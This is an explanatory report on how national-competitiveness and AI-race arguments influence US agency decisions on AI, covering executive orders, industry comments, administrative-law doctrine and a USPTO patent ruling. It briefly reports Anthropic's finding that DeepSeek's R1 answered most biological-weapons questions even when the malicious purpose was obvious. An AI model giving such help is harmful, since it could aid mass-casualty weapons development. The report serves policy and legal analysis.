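# How National Competitiveness Arguments Reshape Administrative Agency Decisions on AI

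## How does a competitiveness argument reach an agency?

An administrative agency is a government body that carries out a particular set of laws. In the United States, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants patents, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods companies may export. Congress has passed few laws specifically on artificial intelligence (AI), so agencies like these do much of the federal government's work on AI, often under statutes decades older than the technology.

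Officials now often justify decisions on AI by pointing to other countries, above all China. A competitiveness argument is the claim that a decision should go one way because that helps the country lead, or not fall behind, in AI. Race framing means presenting AI development as a contest that one nation will win. The two usually appear together, but they don't have to. An official who wants faster patent examination so that American start-ups keep their lead is making a competitiveness argument. The official adds race framing by saying that China will win unless the patents come sooner.

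### What agencies decide, and what they weigh

Agencies act in four main ways, including rulemaking and guidance. In rulemaking, an agency issues a binding general rule, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. In January 2025, for example, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, though it took comments only after publishing the rule. Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets or will apply the law, usually issued without a proposal or public comments. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), for instance, called for Treasury guidance that many AI training courses may qualify as tax-free educational assistance from an employer.

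In adjudication, an agency decides a single case. The Commerce Department decided two when it let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department justified the approvals on its *Artificial Intelligence* web page as promoting "continued American AI dominance". Finally, agencies have enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations to pursue, settle or drop. The administration was asking for that discretion to be used when it called in the Action Plan for a review of the FTC's inherited investigations and past orders.

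When an agency issues a rule, it publishes an explanation that anyone can search for the word "leadership", but when it drops an investigation, it may leave no record. Documented cases therefore probably understate, by an unknown amount, how much the competitiveness argument matters in enforcement.

Different agencies weigh a competitiveness argument against different considerations. A safety consideration is a risk of harm from AI systems that an agency weighs: severe misuse, loss of control over a system, or a product that is unsafe or deceives its users. Statutes also protect interests unrelated to safety, such as authors' income, market competition or patent quality. A US patent examiner asks whether an invention is of an eligible kind, new, useful, not obvious and properly described. Apart from exceptions such as the bar on patents for atomic weapons, the examiner does not ask whether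 the invention is dangerous. The Copyright Office has no general safety mandate either. If the wish to lead in AI persuades the USPTO to grant more software patents, patent quality or a rival firm may suffer, but the office has not set aside a safety concern, because it was not weighing one.

Displacement occurs when an agency weakens or drops a safety consideration it used to weigh, partly because of the competitiveness argument. The main candidates are agencies that were already weighing safety, namely the FTC, BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute.

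### An older idea, and a bipartisan one

The competitiveness framing predates 2025 by several years. In 2019, the first Trump administration issued an order called "Maintaining American Leadership in AI," which *Request for Information*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists among earlier federal policies. By then, Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15, and directed it to advise on American competitiveness in AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Good News for Patentees* (2021).

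Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Its *Final Report* lists members including Safra Catz, then head of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, alongside former officials such as Robert Work, once deputy secretary of defense. So some of the industry that stood to gain from the advice helped write it, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

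Experts supply the competitiveness argument, and people who already wanted the change for other reasons take it up. In its chapter on intellectual property, NSCAI (2021) argued that China was using patent and related policies as a tool of national strategy while the United States had no comprehensive policy. The commissioners listed legal uncertainty about what inventors may patent among the harms and proposed an executive order on the subject. Patent lawyers had fought over that uncertainty for years, largely as a matter of incentives and legal clarity, but the commission made it a matter of national security. Supporters of reform noticed at once, and in March 2021 IPWatchdog told its readers that the report lent "powerful support" to an effort that had failed in the previous Congress.

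The commissioners believed there was a race for AI supremacy, but wrote that it "is not like the space race to the moon." Four years later, the White House called on the country to win the AI race "just like we won the space race." The race to the moon had a finish line, but nobody has shown that the AI race has one. How much a country should give up to finish first depends heavily on whether there is one.

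The Biden administration kept the goal of AI leadership and added safeguards. Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* summarizes it as establishing broad requirements on safety, security and civil rights. A national security memorandum of October 2024 encouraged agencies to try out frontier AI (the most advanced models) and came with a separate framework for managing the risks. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on the infrastructure needed for American "economic competitiveness" in AI.

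President Trump revoked the safety order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, but left the infrastructure order in force until 23 July, according to the legislative notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The delay may only mean that no replacement was ready, though it is also consistent with the wider pattern. Both administrations wanted the country to lead, but they disagreed about whether safeguards were part of leading.

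### The order of January 2025

On 23 January 2025, Trump turned the competitiveness argument into an instruction to agencies by signing Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). An executive order directs how officials use the powers that statutes already give them, but it cannot create new ones. The order's one-sentence policy section commits the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The sentence does not list safety separately, though national security covers some of it.

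Section 5 of Trump's order required his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order and identify whatever was, or might be, inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

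Section 5 was a clear mechanism for displacement. It made a safeguard adopted under the 2023 order a candidate for removal if the safeguard stood in the way of dominance, and it did not require reviewers to ask whether the safeguard worked. But the mechanism was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covered only actions taken under that order. It did not change the statutes that the FTC and BIS enforce, and agency heads still had to follow them.

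### Ten thousand answers to one question

Trump also gave the three advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for the plan through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February. The request had drawn 10,068 responses by the time the comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, archives them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

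The officials asked which actions would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. That wording gave anyone who wanted something from the plan, including more safety testing, good reason to present it as a way to help America win.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made the same argument about several fields of law. Rules bind American companies, but Chinese companies ignore them or never face them, so the rules shrink the US lead and give little protection to anyone. Lehane proposed that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government be shielded from the AI bills before state legislatures, which numbered 781 that year by Lehane's figure. On copyright, Lehane relied on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission, and wrote that if Chinese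 developers could use all the data and American ones had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI also wanted the United States to keep denying advanced chips to China while loosening export terms for a longer list of friendly countries.

The first two steps of this reasoning are often plausible. The third requires an estimate of how much an American laboratory loses if it has to license books or comply with a Californian safety law. Lehane gave no estimate, and he described DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that had caused the alarm, as at best on a par with several American ones.

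Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request* (2025) complained that AI policy had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and national competitiveness. Of the three best-known submissions, it comes closest to asking the government outright to give safety less weight. Yet Google also recommended keeping the existing risk-management rules for AI in national security work. It objected to the Diffusion Rule, arguing that the rule disproportionately burdened US cloud providers, which include Google.

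Google asked the USPTO to keep open inter partes review, a procedure in which companies can challenge a patent after the office has granted it. It argued that foreign owners of bad patents could otherwise block American AI firms. Google was using the rivalry with China to support patent challengers, although the NSCAI had earlier used it to support patent applicants.

Anthropic (2025) also endorsed the goal of American dominance but drew very different conclusions about safety. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models, and said developers should have to run such tests if evidence of critical risks appeared. Part of its evidence was that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. In Anthropic's early tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions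 about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious.

Anthropic also wanted more control over exports. It asked for a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China and a limit below 1,700 advanced chips, about $40 million worth, on what buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review. Google thought the Diffusion Rule was burdensome, while Anthropic thought it had a loophole. So someone who knows that a decision rests on a competitiveness argument still knows little about what the decision does for safety.

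### From the plan to a decision

The White House published the Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, counted over 90 federal policy actions across its three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each heading begins with a paragraph or two on why the topic matters, usually for American leadership, followed by a list of "recommended policy actions", many led by a named agency. One of the broadest has the budget office work with all agencies to find and revise or repeal rules, guidance and other documents that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". This goes well beyond section 5 of the January order, which covered only what agencies did under Biden's order.

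The Plan's items are recommendations, and an agency that adopts one must still act under its own statute. The Plan includes safety, with headings on AI evaluations, incident response, biosecurity and the national security risks of frontier models, but the reason it gives for safety work is different. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, argues for studying the inner workings of AI models because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and a breakthrough would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in such fields. Safety work justified this way is secure while it helps the country compete, but vulnerable wherever it slows somebody down.

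It is hard to establish how much the companies influenced the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. OpenAI's copyright request did not get its own heading in the plan. But the January order came before the submissions, and officials who already sought dominance did not need a company to suggest it. With ten thousand responses, almost any plan would have overlapped with some of them.

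The argument is easier to follow through a single phrase. "Human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" comes from the January 2025 order. Lehane quoted it at the start of OpenAI's submission in March. In July the White House promised the same three things as the reward for winning the race, and the Commerce Department now promises them on its AI page, above a reference to the Plan. Further down the page is the announcement about G42 and Humain, which applies the argument to particular buyers and a specific number of chips.

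Readers cannot tell from the wording whether the goal of dominance influenced the officials who approved those sales. The officials may have had other reasons, commercial or diplomatic, and added the approved language afterwards. The same doubt applies to most decisions of this kind, because agencies seldom disclose their motives when they publish their reasons.

### The White House position in December 2026

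Trump has kept to this framing in later orders. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, December 2025) again linked leadership to national "dominance" and accused Biden of having tried to "paralyze this industry". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, credited the American lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The 2026 order still provides for a form of federal oversight, which *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described as "voluntary", in quotation marks. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (Alston & Bird) stressed that Trump had expressly disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models.

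The position briefly hardened in September. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump played down the need for checks a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. "But whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, adding that winning would help to address the risks (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Even Xi Jinping, China's leader, sounded different from Trump, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

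On 4 October Trump partly changed course by announcing the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it must also prevent too much regulation, if the news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), is right. *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), written by a former intelligence official for the Council on Foreign Relations, described its purpose as leading the global race and protecting the public's interests. The task force had to reconcile cabinet factions that Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, called "fiercely divided".

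The White House AI task force is starting from an accord with six frontier developers, which may let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). By mid-October, the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, its chairs and the company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

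The FTC chairman heads the task force, so competitiveness arguments now reach the agency more directly. In 2025, the president's policy went through an order, a request for comments and a plan before it reached an agency. Now the chairman, whose agency enforces consumer protection law, helps write the policy in discussions with companies that the agency oversees. In October, the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still opened its description of the Plan with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

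## When may an agency lawfully rely on competitiveness?

Federal law has no general rule on whether an agency may consider national competitiveness. That depends on the statute the agency is applying and the form its decision takes. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets procedures for nearly all federal agencies and lets courts strike down agency action that is "arbitrary", "capricious" or otherwise unlawful. An agency that drops a safeguard because the president has declared a policy of AI dominance must still defend the decision under the APA and the statute it is applying.

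### Which reasons count

The leading case on repealing a safety rule concerns airbags and automatic seat belts in cars. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and the transportation secretary ordered manufacturers to phase them in. A new secretary reopened the question in February 1981, citing in particular the car industry's difficulties, and NHTSA then repealed the requirement.

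The agency's official explanation was different. Manufacturers now planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, most of them easy to detach, so NHTSA no longer expected the rule to save many lives for its cost of about $1 billion. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote for the Supreme Court that this explanation was inadequate. As Pierce (2026) summarizes the ruling, the agency had failed to consider an alternative to repeal and had relied on a finding that conflicted with the evidence. If the belts were useless, the fairly obvious alternative was to require airbags.

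Courts still use the test from Justice White's opinion in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to agency expertise. The car manufacturers wanted a more lenient test for repeals, but White rejected it. The opinion does not bar an agency from reopening a safety rule because an industry is in trouble, but the agency must justify the repeal with evidence.

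Some statutes exclude economic arguments. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Companies and several states argued that the EPA should also weigh the cost, since closing whole industries would impoverish people and so damage their health. In the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia accepted that poverty can do this but held that it made no difference, because Congress had known about the danger and dealt with it elsewhere in the act. Many other provisions expressly mentioned costs, so he would not read costs into one that mentioned only health.

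A common argument holds that an agency can protect Americans by relaxing AI safety rules, because strict rules could let China win the AI race and leave Americans less safe. This may be true, but under a provision as narrow as the one in *Whitman*, a court would probably leave the matter to Congress, as Scalia did with the similar argument that costly air quality standards could harm people's health by making them poorer.

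Few provisions are that narrow, and many of the statutes that agencies now apply to AI do not mention competitiveness. Lawyers disagree about whether an agency may consider it when the statute is silent. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, agreed with the result in *Whitman* but pointed out that the Court had left in place lower-court decisions allowing agencies to consider costs unless Congress expressly forbids it. Pierce (2009), in *What Factors Can an Agency Consider in Making a Decision?*, distinguished factors that an agency must, may and must not consider. Courts had long held that an agency may consider a relevant factor that Congress did not mention. Pierce worried that two five-to-four rulings in 2007 could be read as forbidding this, a reading he thought mistaken.

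*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a competitiveness argument. The EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because doing so could make it harder for the president to negotiate with "key developing nations". The court rejected this reason because the statute required the agency to judge whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, and diplomacy had no bearing on that judgment. The majority wrote that the president's broad authority in foreign affairs "does not extend to the refusal to execute domestic laws." It added that if the statute limited the agency's freedom to pursue the president's other priorities, Congress had intended that limit.

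Scalia (2007) dissented, arguing that the statute controlled what the EPA's judgment had to be about once the agency made one, but not its reasons for delaying that judgment. The majority did not decide whether policy concerns could influence what the EPA did after finding a danger. Under the majority's ruling, an agency with a duty to judge whether an AI product is dangerous cannot answer that China is building the same product. It is less clear whether the agency may consider China when choosing a remedy.

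Congress has named leadership as a goal in other statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats American leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security, so BIS can rely on the competitiveness argument without stretching the statute's meaning.

Until 2024, courts accepted any reasonable reading an agency gave an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's view can still persuade them. Where Congress has left a choice to the agency, they check only that it stayed within the limits of that authority. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must establish what power Congress granted before they ask, under *State Farm*, whether the agency used it sensibly.

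An agency can no longer expect judges to agree that a vague phrase like "the public interest" covers national leadership in AI, or that a consumer law from the 1970s creates a duty to test AI models. Officials who want to get rid of a testing rule may therefore do better to argue that the agency never had the power to make it than to argue about competition with China.

### Changing course

Agencies may change their policies, and elections are one reason they do. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices in *State Farm*, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reconsidering a rule's costs and benefits. The law has since moved somewhat towards his view. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat isolated swear words on television as violations after years of letting them pass. The Supreme Court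 held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position. The new policy must be lawful and supported by good reasons, and the agency must believe it is better, but the agency does not have to convince judges that the new reasons are better than the old ones.

An official who cares more about AI leadership than the last one did can therefore give that as the reason for changing a policy, if the statute allows it. Earlier findings of fact are harder to set aside. *Fox* allows courts to ask for more explanation when a new policy contradicts those findings, or when people have relied on the old policy. If an agency once found that a test catches dangerous faults, it has to address that finding.

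The agency must also give its real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the census, supposedly because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court found the official reason contrived and sent the decision back to the agency. But it accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons besides its stated one, and that an administration's priorities may properly prompt a decision.

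A competitiveness argument would be hard to attack as a pretext. Trump has openly declared the goal of dominance, so an agency that cites it is at least citing a real policy. A challenger would need documents showing that the agency used the argument to hide another motive, such as favouring one company, and judges normally look only at the file the agency has put together. The census case was unusual because the challengers obtained evidence from outside that file.

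### Where courts can do less

Before any of these tests applies, a challenger must have standing to sue. As Chief Justice Roberts wrote in his dissent in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, this usually requires a personal injury that is traceable to the challenged conduct and that a court order would probably remedy. The majority found such an injury in the state's loss of coastal land. In *State Farm*, the challengers were insurers. A developer that must pay for safety tests can show a court what they cost, but a person whom the tests might have protected from a future accident has much less evidence of injury. People who want less safety regulation can therefore get into court more easily than people who want more.

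Guidance is harder to challenge than a rule. The APA exempts it from notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments. Courts also review only "final" action, which ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. Much guidance has no legal consequences. The patent office's guidance on what inventors may patent, for example, does not bind the courts. But an agency cannot avoid review just by calling a settled position provisional. In *Whitman*, the EPA argued that its policy for carrying out a new ozone standard was not yet final. The Supreme Court reviewed it anyway and found it unlawful.

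Another exception to notice and comment covers rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Describing AI as a race between countries can make almost any AI rule sound like foreign affairs. Courts have generally wanted more than an international connection, such as some reason to think that a public debate would damage relations with another country. The exception applies only to rulemaking procedure, so a court can still consider whether the rule is arbitrary.

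An agency's decision not to enforce the law is much harder to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections because it had not approved them for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency has to ration its staff and money, that it does not coerce anyone by leaving them alone, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge. The presumption does not apply if Congress has set guidelines for enforcement. The Court also left open whether courts may review a refusal when an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, or adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its duties.

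Despite *Chaney*, courts can still review some agency decisions that look like inaction. Justice White had treated the repeal of a safety rule as a reversal that needs reasons, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* concerned a refusal to make a rule. But if an agency keeps a rule and quietly stops enforcing it, courts usually won't review that decision.

Congress has given agencies the most latitude on export controls. The U.S. Code exempts officials exercising powers under the 2018 act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with narrow exceptions for penalty cases. BIS could therefore issue the AI Diffusion Rule before taking comments. An earlier export law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, had a nearly identical exemption but stated that Congress wanted proposals and public comment where practicable. A company that objects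 to a chip rule can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, but it cannot use the APA to challenge the rule as arbitrary. People who think BIS has loosened a control too far cannot use the APA that way either.

### The president and the commissioners

Courts review decisions after officials make them, but a president who can dismiss those officials has influence from the start. BIS, NIST and the patent office all belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The FTC was more insulated from the president because Congress gave it five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

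In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on removing commissioners violated the Constitution, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies under some 80 statutes. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, classed all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone.

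The ruling changed less at the FTC than it might have, because the justices had already let Slaughter's removal take effect in 2025 while the case was pending. By June 2026 the commission had only two members. The ruling may matter more for other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar removal protections at dozens of agencies are now precarious. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices kept those protections for the Federal Reserve's governors. They have not settled whether Trump could dismiss the Register of Copyrights, who stays in office while her case continues, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*.

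Roberts argues for presidential control because the president is the only member of the executive branch whom voters choose. If one person is in charge and things go badly, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire." Roberts also doesn't think independent commissions stand above politics, because shielding them from the president tends to give Congress, rather than experts, more influence over them.

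This argument applies fairly well to competitiveness. How much risk a country should accept to keep a lead in AI is largely a question of values, and a machine learning specialist has no better claim to answer it than anyone else. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts but wrote separately, suggested that policymaking nearly always involves tradeoffs of this kind, even when technical experts do it.

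Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that some decisions should also depend on "judgment, expertise, and the public good", including those on nuclear energy, consumer products and chemical hazards. She pointed out that officials are poorly placed to resist someone who can fire them at any moment. Reserving seats for both parties means little if the president can fire every member from the other party. The ABA Journal reported that some former agency officials had the same worry about politicized rules on product safety. Even Justice Gorsuch was uneasy. Congress gave these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge cases on the understanding that they were independent. The president now controls those powers, and Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

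Sotomayor's argument is strongest on questions of fact. An election does not change whether a safety test finds dangerous faults, but the president can now choose the people who decide whether it did. Roberts's argument works only if voters can see what the agency did, and they may see no sign of a dropped investigation.

*Slaughter* did not change the tests in *State Farm* or *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices have never questioned general procedural laws like the APA, and that Congress could add others, such as one requiring a minimum number of members for a vote. A commissioner who wants to please the White House still needs a reason that the statute allows, at least when a court can require one. The president has the most influence over the FTC, and courts the least, when commissioners choose which cases to bring, because they seldom have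 to give reasons for those choices. Roberts quoted an earlier ruling that it is for the executive to "decide how to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue legal actions".

### One testing requirement, dropped four ways

A hypothetical case shows how much the form of a decision matters. Suppose Congress created a Home Robot Safety Commission and told it to protect users from "unreasonable risk of injury". In 2024 the commission required AI-controlled care robots to pass a laboratory test before sale, after finding that the test exposed a dangerous fault in one in ten designs. Two years later, new commissioners dropped the test "to preserve national leadership".

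If the commission repeals the care-robot test by rule, it has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. It might try to skip the comments by citing China and claiming the foreign affairs exception, but a court would ask how a test for care robots relates to diplomacy. If an insurer sues after the repeal and leadership is the only reason given, the commission would probably lose, because its statute is about injuries. Its lawyers could reply that calling a risk "unreasonable" means weighing it against costs, and that a lost lead is a cost. Some judges might accept that, but the commission would still have to explain why it no longer worries about the one design in ten and why it didn't try a quicker test first.

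The court could cancel the repeal, which would leave the test in force, or send the matter back for a better explanation. If the commissioners then produced good evidence that the faults were trivial, they could repeal the rule again and would probably win in court, but the sentence about leadership wouldn't have helped their case.

Now suppose the commission leaves the rule alone and issues guidance saying that staff will accept a manufacturer's own assurance instead of a laboratory result. If staff must follow the guidance, it in effect changes the rule, and a court can set it aside because the commission skipped notice and comment. The court wouldn't need to discuss leadership. If the guidance only allows staff to consider such assurances, the court will probably dismiss the suit as premature.

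The commission could also exempt a single robot, citing its maker's importance to the national lead. The commission and the maker would both be happy with that result, so a challenge would have to come from someone else, most plausibly a rival that paid for its own tests. If the rival can show an injury, the court can ask whether the statute permits exemptions at all, whether national leadership is a permitted ground for one, and why the rival didn't get the same treatment. The court can cancel the exemption, but its order will cover only that robot. If nobody sues, the next manufacturer will cite the exemption as a precedent.

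Or the commissioners can keep the rule but tell staff not to pursue companies that skip the test. Under *Chaney*, a court would almost certainly dismiss the insurer's suit unless the statute requires the commission to act on violations or the commissioners have adopted a written policy so broad that it amounts to abandoning their duties. Manufacturers would benefit less from this than from a repeal, since later commissioners could start enforcing the rule again, and cautious companies may keep testing for that reason. Since *Slaughter*, the president can replace commissioners who refuse to go along with such a plan, even though a statute used to protect them from removal.

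## How has AI leadership changed what the US patent office will patent?

In September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, the new USPTO director, John Squires, overturned part of a ruling against Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and warned that refusing to patent AI inventions would endanger American leadership. Applicants have since won more appeals inside the office, but examiners' decisions have changed much less, and the courts have not followed.

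### When is an algorithm too abstract to patent?

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The numbered sentences at the end of the application, called claims, define exactly what the owner could stop others from doing. Under Section 101 of the Patent Act, examiners decide whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented at all, a requirement known as subject matter eligibility. The section covers any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, but the Supreme Court excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The justices worry that a patent on a basic tool of science would hold up everyone who needs the tool.

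Judges apply these exclusions with a two-step test from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). They first ask whether the claim, read as a whole, is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an "inventive concept", something that makes the claim significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't count, so a claim to calculating an average by computer would fail. A claim to a new way of organizing data so that computers find it faster could pass at the first step.

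The *Alice* test is hard to apply to machine learning. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measured error. Every step is a calculation, and the Supreme Court has treated mathematical algorithms as abstract ideas since 1972. A judge can describe nearly any training method as either mathematics on a generic computer or better technology, depending on how sympathetic the judge is. Borella and DeGroft (2026), who track these cases for a patent law blog, consider the test so malleable that decision-makers can reach almost any result while appearing to follow precedent.

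### The DeepMind application

DeepMind's method addresses "catastrophic forgetting". A model trained on one task and then another often gets worse at the first, because the new training overwrites parameters that the first task needed. The method first estimates how important each parameter is to the first task, using an approximate posterior distribution, which describes which parameter values are probable given the training data. Training on the second task then minimizes an objective function that includes a penalty based on those estimates.

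One simple penalty of this kind multiplies each parameter's importance by the square of its change. Moving a parameter of importance 10 by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the penalty, while moving one of importance 0.1 by the same amount adds only 0.004. Training therefore barely changes the first parameter but can change the second freely. The developer can store one model for both tasks instead of one for each.

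The examiner rejected the application because the method looked obvious in light of earlier publications. DeepMind appealed to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's internal tribunal. In March 2025, the board upheld the rejection in USPTO's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), with one judge disagreeing. All three judges also added a new rejection, on the grounds that the claims were not eligible for a patent. They read every step as part of a mathematical algorithm and found that the only other elements were generic computer parts.

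DeepMind asked the USPTO judges to reconsider, pointing to the saved storage and the preserved skills. They refused in July, citing an April Federal Circuit ruling, *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, for the point that repeated training is inherent in machine learning and so cannot count as a technological improvement.

On 8 August the USPTO convened an Appeals Review Panel to reconsider the eligibility rejection. The office created these panels in 2023 so its leadership could revisit board decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math*. The acting director had recused herself, and Squires was not yet in office. The Senate confirmed Squires on 18 September, as Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) notes. Eight days later he replaced one of the panel's three members and wrote its decision.

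### How much did leadership matter to the result?

The panel accepted that the claim contained an abstract idea, the calculation of the posterior distribution, and DeepMind had not disputed this. But it disagreed with the board about the claim as a whole. It relied mainly on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit held that software can improve computer technology just as hardware can. The panel found such an improvement in DeepMind's description of a single model that learns new tasks, keeps its old skills and needs less storage. It also found that the claim itself reflected this improvement, citing the wording about training on the second task "while protecting performance" on the first. The claim therefore passed the first step of *Alice*.

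Squires turned to the national interest only after this finding, writing that a categorical exclusion of AI innovations "jeopardizes America's leadership in this critical emerging technology". The panel gave no evidence for this statement, and no step of its legal analysis depends on it. The statement could hardly have supported the result anyway, because whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea is a question of law. The country's need for AI patents has as little bearing on that question as diplomacy had on the danger of greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

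The leadership argument probably did more to make the case prominent. Squires joined a panel that could have ruled without a new director, and on 4 November the office designated the decision precedential, so the board must now follow it in similar cases (USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025)). Only one earlier board decision on eligibility, from 2013, had that status, according to Dinsmore's *New USPTO Director Immediately Wades into the 101 Subject Matter Eligibility Mess*. A practitioner's article, Law360's *USPTO's New Patentability Focus Helps Emerging Tech*, calls the office's new direction a policy shift focused on US leadership. But the office had ordered the review before Squires arrived, and Squires also believed the board had ignored settled case law, which is an ordinary reason to correct it publicly.

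DeepMind did not get its patent from this decision, because the panel left the obviousness rejection in place. Squires took this to show that the rules on novelty, obviousness and description were the proper tools for limiting the scope of patents, and that examiners should focus on them.

### Guidance and what examiners did with it

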